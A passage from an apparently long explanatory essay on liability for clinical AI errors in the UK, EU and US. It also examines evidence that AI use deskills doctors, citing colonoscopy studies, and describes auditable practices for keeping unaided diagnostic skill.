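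All of this requires logs. NHS Resolution wants organisations to know which tools and versions they were using at any given time, what they used them for, and which literature a tool pointed to. The GP recorded "version 3.1" in the notes, but only the practice can keep the record of what that version was approved for.

A practice with four doctors can't afford a data team. If every practice had to test every tool, many would go without the tools or falsely certify that they had tested them. It makes more sense for a national or regional body to do the large tests once and publish the results. Each practice would still have to check that the tool behaves as expected on its own patients, for instance by running the same fifty old records through it after each update.

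### When the hospital pays

NHS Resolution considers patients who sue over AI in England far more likely to claim against the NHS organisation that treated them than against the developer.

An NHS trust, the body that runs one or more hospitals, is vicariously liable for its employees' negligence, so it normally pays when a hospital doctor carelessly follows a model's bad advice. It can also be negligent itself, for example if it installs an untested tool or doesn't train its staff. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* lists both failures, along with weak oversight of AI-driven decisions, as ways an organisation can share liability.

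A trust may also owe a *non-delegable duty*, a duty to make sure that care is taken, whoever provides it. A trust with this duty can be liable for a contractor's negligence even if it chose the contractor sensibly. The leading case is *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), in which a girl suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson that the council had contracted out. The Supreme Court held that such a duty can arise when a vulnerable person is in the defendant's care and has no control over how the defendant provides it, and the defendant delegates an essential part of that care to someone who performs it negligently. Hospital patients are a standard example.

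How this duty applies to AI is unsettled. If a trust pays an outside company to read its scans, and the company carelessly misses a tumour, the trust may well be liable. If the trust only buys software for its own doctors, the arrangement looks more like buying a thermometer, because the doctors still provide the care. The trust would also be liable only if someone had been negligent. A model can't be negligent, so the patient would have to show that the company was. The duty has limits even where people do the work. In *Farraj v King's Healthcare NHS Trust* (2009), a London hospital was not liable for an outside laboratory's mistake with a sample, partly because the woman concerned had not been admitted as a patient.

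NHS Resolution's schemes cover negligence claims that involve AI, including claims from research and pilot projects in which a trust treats NHS patients. Cover continues even if staff used a tool in ways their organisation hadn't approved, as long as they were treating NHS patients in the course of their employment. This is sensible, because patients' compensation shouldn't depend on whether a doctor followed the practice's AI policy. But the schemes won't pay to defend a criminal charge of gross negligence, and a doctor can still have to answer to the regulator for using an unapproved chatbot.

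Under the schemes, the public pays most of the damages for NHS care, so the term "liability sink" applies less literally to NHS doctors than to those in private practice. NHS doctors still bear the burden of the complaint, the investigation and the worry, but they usually won't pay the patient.

NHS Resolution advises organisations to recover some of the money through their contracts, which should require the manufacturer to hold enough indemnity cover and set out how the NHS can reclaim what it pays to a patient. Some suppliers instead want the hospital to cover their losses. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the American Medical Association (AMA) has criticised these indemnification clauses. A hospital that agrees to one could end up paying for mistakes that only the supplier could have prevented.

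### What developers owe doctors

A developer is in the best position to prevent an error that affects every user. If a model underestimates the likelihood of blood clots in patients with wheeze, the developer can correct the error once, while thousands of GPs would each have to notice it in their own patients. So the developer should provide evidence about the tool, state its limits and announce changes.

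In Great Britain, manufacturers of low-risk medical devices declare for themselves that their devices meet the rules, while approved bodies independently assess medium-risk and high-risk devices. UK Human Rights Blog's *National Commission calls for evidence on the regulation of AI in healthcare* (2026) explains that since June 2025 manufacturers have also had to monitor devices in use, investigate and report serious problems, fix them and inform customers. None of these rules apply to a general chatbot that does not count as a medical device.

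Developers need to be specific about a model's limits. A general disclaimer such as "This model can make mistakes" mostly protects the company. It is true, but it gives a GP no reason to doubt one answer more than another. If the developer instead wrote "We tested this on 4,000 adults with breathlessness, of whom 12 were pregnant" (invented numbers), a GP would have a reason to be cautious about the model's answers for a pregnant patient.

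Notices of new versions matter because a test of one version is weak evidence about the next. Suppose the invented practice audited version 3.1 and found that it named a clot in 10% of breathless patients without one. The maker then releases version 3.2 unannounced, and the rate rises to 50%. In the earlier calculation, this would cut the chance of a clot after such a suggestion from about 7% to 1.6%, below the threshold for testing. A GP unaware of the change would give the suggestion far too much weight.

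Developers and hospitals disagree about who should do the monitoring. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to do it, because opaque systems make flaws hard for a hospital to find. AdvaMed, the American trade group for device makers, wants the FDA to avoid monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Hospitals and developers need to work together, since only hospitals have the data on patients' outcomes and they don't have the developer's access to the model.

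### The gap in British product liability

The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers strictly liable for defective products in Great Britain, so an injured person has to prove the defect and the harm but not negligence. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* explains that the Act currently covers AI only when it is part of a physical product. If faulty software in an ultrasound machine misses a tumour, the patient may be able to claim under the Act. If the same software runs on the hospital's computers, the patient has to prove that its developer was negligent, and the developer will hold much of the evidence. There seems to be little reason for the patient's rights to depend on where the software runs.

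Even for physical products, NHS Resolution warns that the Act may not help with harm that appears late. This is probably because a claim under the Act expires ten years after the producer supplied the product. A missed slow-growing cancer could take that long to show.

In *Closing the AI liability gap* (June 2026), the Medical Protection Society asks the government to classify AI systems as products subject to strict liability. It argues that doctors will use AI more readily if they know who is liable, and that developers will build safer tools if they pay for defects. The society has an interest in this because it pays to defend doctors whom patients sue, but that has no bearing on whether its argument about incentives is sound.

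Its two invented cases are less convincing than its general argument. In one, an AI system recommends a higher dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, for a 69-year-old woman who has recently had diarrhoea and vomiting. The GP follows the advice and she bleeds so badly that she needs surgery. The society wants the developer to share the liability, though the case illustrates why the doctor must check the advice as well as it illustrates a faulty tool. The system had received her blood tests, but nothing in the case suggests that it had received information about her illness, which she had reported and which can make warfarin act more strongly.

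In the other case, AI finds nothing wrong on a chest X-ray, and a radiologist, reassured, misses an abnormality that should have led to more tests. The patient dies of lung cancer. The society says both the radiologist and the developer should have been liable, which seems right if the tool was defective. But a tool that finds 95% of cancers will miss one in twenty even when it works as described, and a court would have to decide whether that is a defect.

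In 2001 the High Court in England held that blood infected with hepatitis C was defective under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, although nobody could then have detected the virus in a particular bag, because the public was entitled to expect clean blood. Nobody is entitled to expect a chatbot to be always right, so strict liability would help most with errors well outside the limits the developer had stated. This is another reason to make developers state those limits precisely.

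The EU has already closed much of the gap. Its new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 2026, counts software as a product, including standalone AI. According to the society's summary, developers can be liable for unsafe updates and can't use contracts to limit or exclude their liability. When the technology's complexity makes it excessively difficult for a patient to prove that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, courts may presume either one if it is at least probable.

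The United Kingdom doesn't have to adopt the directive, although it is expected to apply in Northern Ireland from 9 December 2026. A patient in Belfast could then have a claim that a patient in Glasgow harmed by the same software would not. The Law Commission, which advises the government on reforming the law of England and Wales, is reviewing product liability, including for AI. The health department told Pulse in June that it would review the society's recommendations.

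A white paper that the society supported suggests that, until the law changes, AI tools should give clinicians information instead of recommendations. For a language model, that could mean listing the findings for and against a clot without ranking it against other diagnoses. The doctor would have less to defer to, but might also benefit less, because an unranked list does less to correct a GP who has ranked a dangerous condition too low.

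### The American Medical Association's policies

The AMA adopted policies on decision-support tools at its annual meeting in June 2026. According to *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026), doctors should get enough information to make sound decisions with a tool. This may include its data sources and a grade for the evidence behind its advice, since a large randomised trial is much better evidence than a report of one patient. The AMA will also work with specialist societies, regulators and developers on standards for validating the tools and linking their advice to supporting evidence. It will encourage medical schools and other educators to teach doctors how to interpret the tools.

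These aims are worthwhile, but developers don't have to pursue them. Grades could also help when citations alone mislead. Some physicians in Chanda's study might have kept their own correct answers if they had seen that a passage apparently supporting a wrong answer described a single patient.

The AMA asks for more when insurers use AI to refuse payment for care. It wants insurers to disclose their tools' version history, and wants the tools audited every year and after any material change to the model. Henry reports no such demand for tools that advise doctors on diagnosis, where an unannounced change could do at least as much harm. According to the AMA, the June policies do state that AI should assist doctors and not make decisions autonomously.

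In an autumn issue brief on liability, the AMA divided responsibility among physicians, developers and healthcare organisations, and argued that doctors shouldn't have to stand between AI and patient harm when so much is outside their control (Vaidya 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). In November, Bettelheim reports, it went further, seeking laws to protect doctors from liability when a tool they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limits, and hospitals, insurers and vendors to take responsibility for harmful errors if they make doctors use a particular product.

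Making hospitals responsible for compulsory tools is a good idea, because a hospital that takes away the doctor's choice should answer for the choice it made. The shield for doctors is harder to justify. A doctor who uses a tool with reasonable care already has a defence to negligence, so the shield would mainly help doctors who used a tool as its maker intended but checked its answer carelessly. It could also spare careful doctors years of litigation, but it would weaken doctors' reason to check the tool's answers. The Medical Protection Society's proposal is better for patients, because it would let them sue the developer as well as the doctor. Neither proposal would do much for a GP who chose to use a general chatbot whose maker says it isn't for diagnosis.

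### When no doctor reviews the case

All these duties depend on a doctor looking at the answer before it reaches the patient, and some systems now diagnose or prescribe without that check. In Utah, a state office is running a pilot in which AI renews prescriptions, although the state's medical licensing board asked for its suspension in April 2026. Public Citizen and the other groups say that physicians in several such pilots review only an initial set of cases, after which the AI acts independently. They object that a renewal can require judgement about side effects, overdue blood tests and new medicines, and that there is little independent evidence of safety. FSMB's *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026) describes a group set up in May to draft recommendations for state boards, particularly on AI that works with little or no direct physician supervision. The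 AMA wants such tools to work at the direction of the treating physician. Medical bodies have a good reason to want a named clinician. If a system wrongly renews a blood thinner and the patient bleeds, a licensing board can investigate a doctor and suspend their licence, but it has no such power over software. These bodies also have a professional interest in keeping the work for doctors, and automatic renewal might well help patients who would otherwise run out of medicine while waiting for an appointment.

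## Keeping the ability to diagnose without the model

Medical bodies want a clinician to review a model's answer, but the review protects the patient only if the clinician could have judged the case without the model. The GP in the invented case set aside the possibility of a clot because they had examined the patient's legs, knew which findings make a clot unlikely and could roughly estimate the risk. A GP without those skills could still have read the answer and recorded it as reviewed.

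Keeping up one's diagnostic skill is part of the duty of care, because doctors catch a model's mistakes largely with the same skill that the model might replace. A calculator doesn't pose this problem to the same degree, since a doctor who has forgotten long division can still recognize an absurd dose. New Zealand's rule is that doctors should use AI only where they could interpret its output. Read strictly, this would stop a doctor from using a model in any area where relying on it had eroded the doctor's skill.

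### Losing a skill, never gaining it, and learning it wrong

*Deskilling* is losing a skill by leaving it to a machine. An experienced GP who asks a model about every breathless patient might, after some years, stop thinking of anaemia unprompted. *Never-skilling* is not acquiring the skill in the first place. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, give the example of a student who has a model list the causes of sudden breathlessness and so never learns to tell a heart problem from a lung problem. *Mis-skilling* is learning something false from the model. In the invented case, a GP who accepted the model's doubtful reason for ranking a clot second might give too much weight to old flights in the next fifty patients. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits the three terms to Berzin and Topol.

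Never-skilling may be the hardest to put right. In the Guardian, Simar Bajaj, a medical student and journalist, and the trauma surgeon Joseph Sakran argue that a doctor who has forgotten how to reason may relearn it, but one who never learned may not be able to (reported in 凤凰网, *专家警示医学生过度依赖AI*, 2026).

Never-skilling can affect experienced doctors too, because a GP with thirty years in practice may never have seen a particular rare disease. If the GP takes a model's answer without working through the findings, they may be no better prepared for the next case.

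### What happened to doctors who look for growths in the bowel

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to mark suspected growths on the screen. They compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.

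The study had no comparison group of doctors who went without AI over the same months, so something else may have caused the fall in adenoma detection. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the published criticisms. The patients examined before and after AI was introduced differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find, and Budzyń's team did not report how long the doctors spent looking. Two other measures, the number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly. Critics find that hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill, though advanced growths are uncommon enough that a study of this size could easily miss a decline in their detection.

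A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill among doctors after researchers took away the AI they had been using. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI, and counted those in which the doctor found a polyp (any growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 mm.

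| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the start and the end. But the result for experienced doctors is compatible with a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. AI had not helped the experienced doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it. The inexperienced doctors did find more with it, but they were also gaining practice for well over a year, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

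Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a difference in timing might explain why the two studies disagree. The Polish doctors did their unaided examinations while still using AI on other patients, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Any loss of skill might therefore fade once doctors stop using AI. That would do little to reassure GPs, who seem to work more like the Polish doctors, asking a model about some patients and seeing others without it, often on the same morning.

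Training with AI may even improve unaided work. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared three doctors who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it, over each doctor's first 1,000 independent examinations, all done without AI. The AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others, and spent about a minute longer looking, perhaps because the alerts had taught them to be thorough. But with only three doctors in each group, one unusually careful person could account for much of the gap, however many patients they examined.

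### Nobody has run the test for diagnosis

No published study appears to have measured whether doctors who use a language model for weeks or months become worse at diagnosing without it. Sánchez searched four databases up to August 2026 and appraised only one study of skill retention, the Polish colonoscopy study. Spotting a growth on a screen depends heavily on attention, while working out why someone is breathless depends more on memory and reasoning, so we can't infer from the colonoscopy results whether using a language model weakens diagnostic skill.

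Trials of language models mostly measure how well people do while they have the model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students worked on written cases, and those with a model got 77.5% right, compared with 32.4% for those without. This large gain doesn't show whether the students with the model learned anything they could later use without it.

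Two experiments outside medicine give some reason for concern. In *Borrowed or kept?*, people did a writing task and were tested on their reasoning 20 minutes later without AI. Those told to adopt the AI's output reasoned worse than people who had never had it, but those who had to commit to their own position before consulting it did not. A drop after 20 minutes does not show a lasting loss of skill, however. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied software developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI help understood the library less well and were worse at finding errors in code, the skill they would need to check an AI's work. Some ways of using AI preserved learning, and in those the developers kept thinking for themselves.

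A direct test of this ability would not be hard to add to a larger trial. A written test at the end of the Kenyan trial, with AI Consult switched off for everyone, could have shown whether the officers who had used it were better or worse at diagnosing on their own than those who hadn't.

### What the College asks, and what doctors fear

According to Psychiatric Times, the competence guidepost in the American College of Physicians' position paper warns that relying too much on AI could erode diagnostic and clinical skills, particularly among trainees and less experienced physicians. The paper calls on physicians and trainees to recommit to the core competencies of patient care while developing new ones specific to AI.

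This is a sound statement of the duty, but it gives doctors no way to know whether they have met it. A doctor who uses a model every day may sincerely believe that their independent judgement is intact and never be in a situation that would show otherwise.

In the American Medical Association's 2026 survey, 88% of physicians were at least mildly concerned about loss of skills. While 70% were somewhat or very concerned about the skills of medical students and residents (doctors in specialist training), 40% were as concerned about their colleagues' skills and 28% about their own. Some of that gap is reasonable, since these physicians mostly learned to diagnose before chatbots existed. Some of it probably reflects the common belief that other people are more easily led. Among physicians with less than ten years in practice, 35% were concerned for their own skills, compared with 21% of those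 with more than thirty. These figures measure concern and are not evidence that anyone has lost a skill.

### Junior doctors

In The Straits Times' *AI made me a better doctor. It may be making doctors-in-training worse* (2026), the physician Rachael Bedard describes the split between generations in her own practice. She is confident that she has mastered what doctors do but less confident about keeping up with the facts, so AI fills that gap. Her students and residents have the opposite gap, in mastering what doctors do rather than in keeping up with the facts.

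Bajaj and Sakran explain how the harm could arise. When a senior doctor asked a trainee for possible diagnoses, the trainee used to struggle, give an incomplete list and learn from what was missing, sometimes with embarrassment. Now the trainee can ask a chatbot and present a nearly perfect list that includes conditions they hadn't thought of, so nobody, including the trainee, discovers the gap in their knowledge.

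The argument is persuasive, but it shows only that trainees shouldn't see the model's list of possible diagnoses before they have tried to write their own. A trainee who writes a list and then compares it with the model's gets the same correction, at any hour and without the humiliation, which probably silences as many people as it teaches.

### The case for letting some skills go

Medicine has let skills lapse before. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and health-system executive, says he used to worry that surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, they can deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

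Models may also teach. *Applications of Artificial Intelligence–Driven Chatbots in University Level Dental Education* describes a 2025 study by Yilmaz and colleagues in which 110 dental students took a 15-question test on diagnosing from X-rays. Half then received study guides that ChatGPT wrote about their mistakes, and the other half learned only which answers were wrong. On a later test, the first group gained 3.6 points and the second 1.3. The second group got almost no feedback, so a teacher's written comments might have worked as well, but few teachers have time to write them for 55 students. In *Large language models in emergency medicine education*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) see similar promise in using simulated patients to rehearse emergencies that a trainee might otherwise not meet for years.

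The arithmetic favours this side more than its critics tend to admit. The doctor in the earlier worked example was right for 700 of 1,000 patients alone and 827 with a model that was right for 850. If years of reliance cut the doctor's unaided figure to 600, but the doctor still accepted and rejected advice at the same rates, the doctor would be right for 787 with the model. That is worse than 827 but still much better than 700. On average, patients would do better than with the doctor's original unaided accuracy as long as the model was available for more than about 54% of them.

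The calculation assumes that the model's accuracy stays the same, but that accuracy depends on what the doctor types in. A GP who no longer thinks to ask about contraceptive pills or look at the legs will send a poorer description. If that cuts the model's accuracy from 85% to 75%, the doctor is right for only 740 patients, and most of the gain is lost. In *Reducing misdiagnoses and cognitive errors using virtual patients and automated feedback*, students spent an average of 9.0 minutes on the patient's history when they diagnosed the case correctly and 6.2 minutes when they didn't. This doesn't prove that the extra time led to the right diagnosis, but it fits the view that the work before the diagnosis matters.

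Letting a skill lapse is also safer when the tool is always available and its failures are obvious. Keyhole surgery largely meets both conditions, since the equipment is in the operating theatre and a bleeding vessel shows on the screen. A chatbot meets them poorly. It may be unavailable on a home visit without a signal, during an outage, or when the patient refuses its use, and its wrong answers look like its right ones. A patient with a missed clot leaves looking much like a patient with asthma, and the GP may not hear about the clot for weeks, or at all if the patient moves away.

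According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), the physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis, but hold that doctors must keep the work of weighing a patient's circumstances, accepting risk and answering for the outcome. They are right about accountability, but the work they reserve for doctors overlaps with diagnosis. The decision not to order a D-dimer for the invented patient, for example, rested on a diagnostic estimate that her chance of a clot was 1%.

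A GP probably doesn't need to remember the full list of rare causes of breathlessness, because a model or a textbook can supply it. It is much harder to do without the ability to take a history, examine a patient, judge roughly how likely a disease is and recognise someone who is dangerously ill, because the GP needs these skills to use the model at all.

### Practices that someone can check

Telling doctors to maintain their diagnostic skills achieves little unless someone can check whether they have. Three practices produce records that allow this, but the evidence for each is limited.

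| Practice | What it leaves to check | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| Regular cases without the model | The number of cases and the answers | No trial in diagnosis |
| Trainees commit to a diagnosis first | A first list, saved before the model's | The writing experiment, outside medicine |
| Audit of unaided accuracy | The share of diagnoses that were right, year by year | Researchers have measured students this way, but not whether auditing preserves skill |

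Bajaj and Sakran want trainees to regularly handle cases without AI, and compare this to the US aviation regulator's advice that pilots should sometimes switch off the autopilot. Experienced doctors could do the same. Old cases with known diagnoses are a better choice than live ones, because it would be hard to justify withholding a useful tool from a patient so that the doctor can practice. Ten cases a year at five minutes each would take under an hour, though it is unknown whether ten is enough.

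Liu and colleagues recommend a method of supervision called DEFT-AI, in which trainees state their own diagnostic reasoning before they see the AI's recommendations. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, answering first did not make physicians more accurate on the case in front of them, so the reason to do it is to help trainees learn. Suppose a trainee at the invented GP's practice sees a breathless patient, writes "asthma, chest infection, anxiety" and then opens the tool, which adds a clot and anaemia. The trainee now knows of two gaps, and the supervisor can ask which findings would separate the five diagnoses. Had the trainee opened the tool first, the supervisor would have seen five good suggestions and missed the gaps.

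**Audit.** In the virtual-patient study, 1,066 students completed 12,400 cases and misdiagnosed 20.1% of them, so measuring unaided accuracy on a large scale is feasible. An auditor could learn little from one doctor's results, because an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70% would require roughly 290 cases before and 290 after. Thirty GPs who each did ten cases a year would complete 300 a year, so a group of practices could learn whether its doctors as a whole were becoming less accurate, though not which of them.

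Results from tests of unaided diagnosis would have to be used for learning, because a doctor who could lose a job over a bad score would have a strong reason to consult a chatbot during the test.
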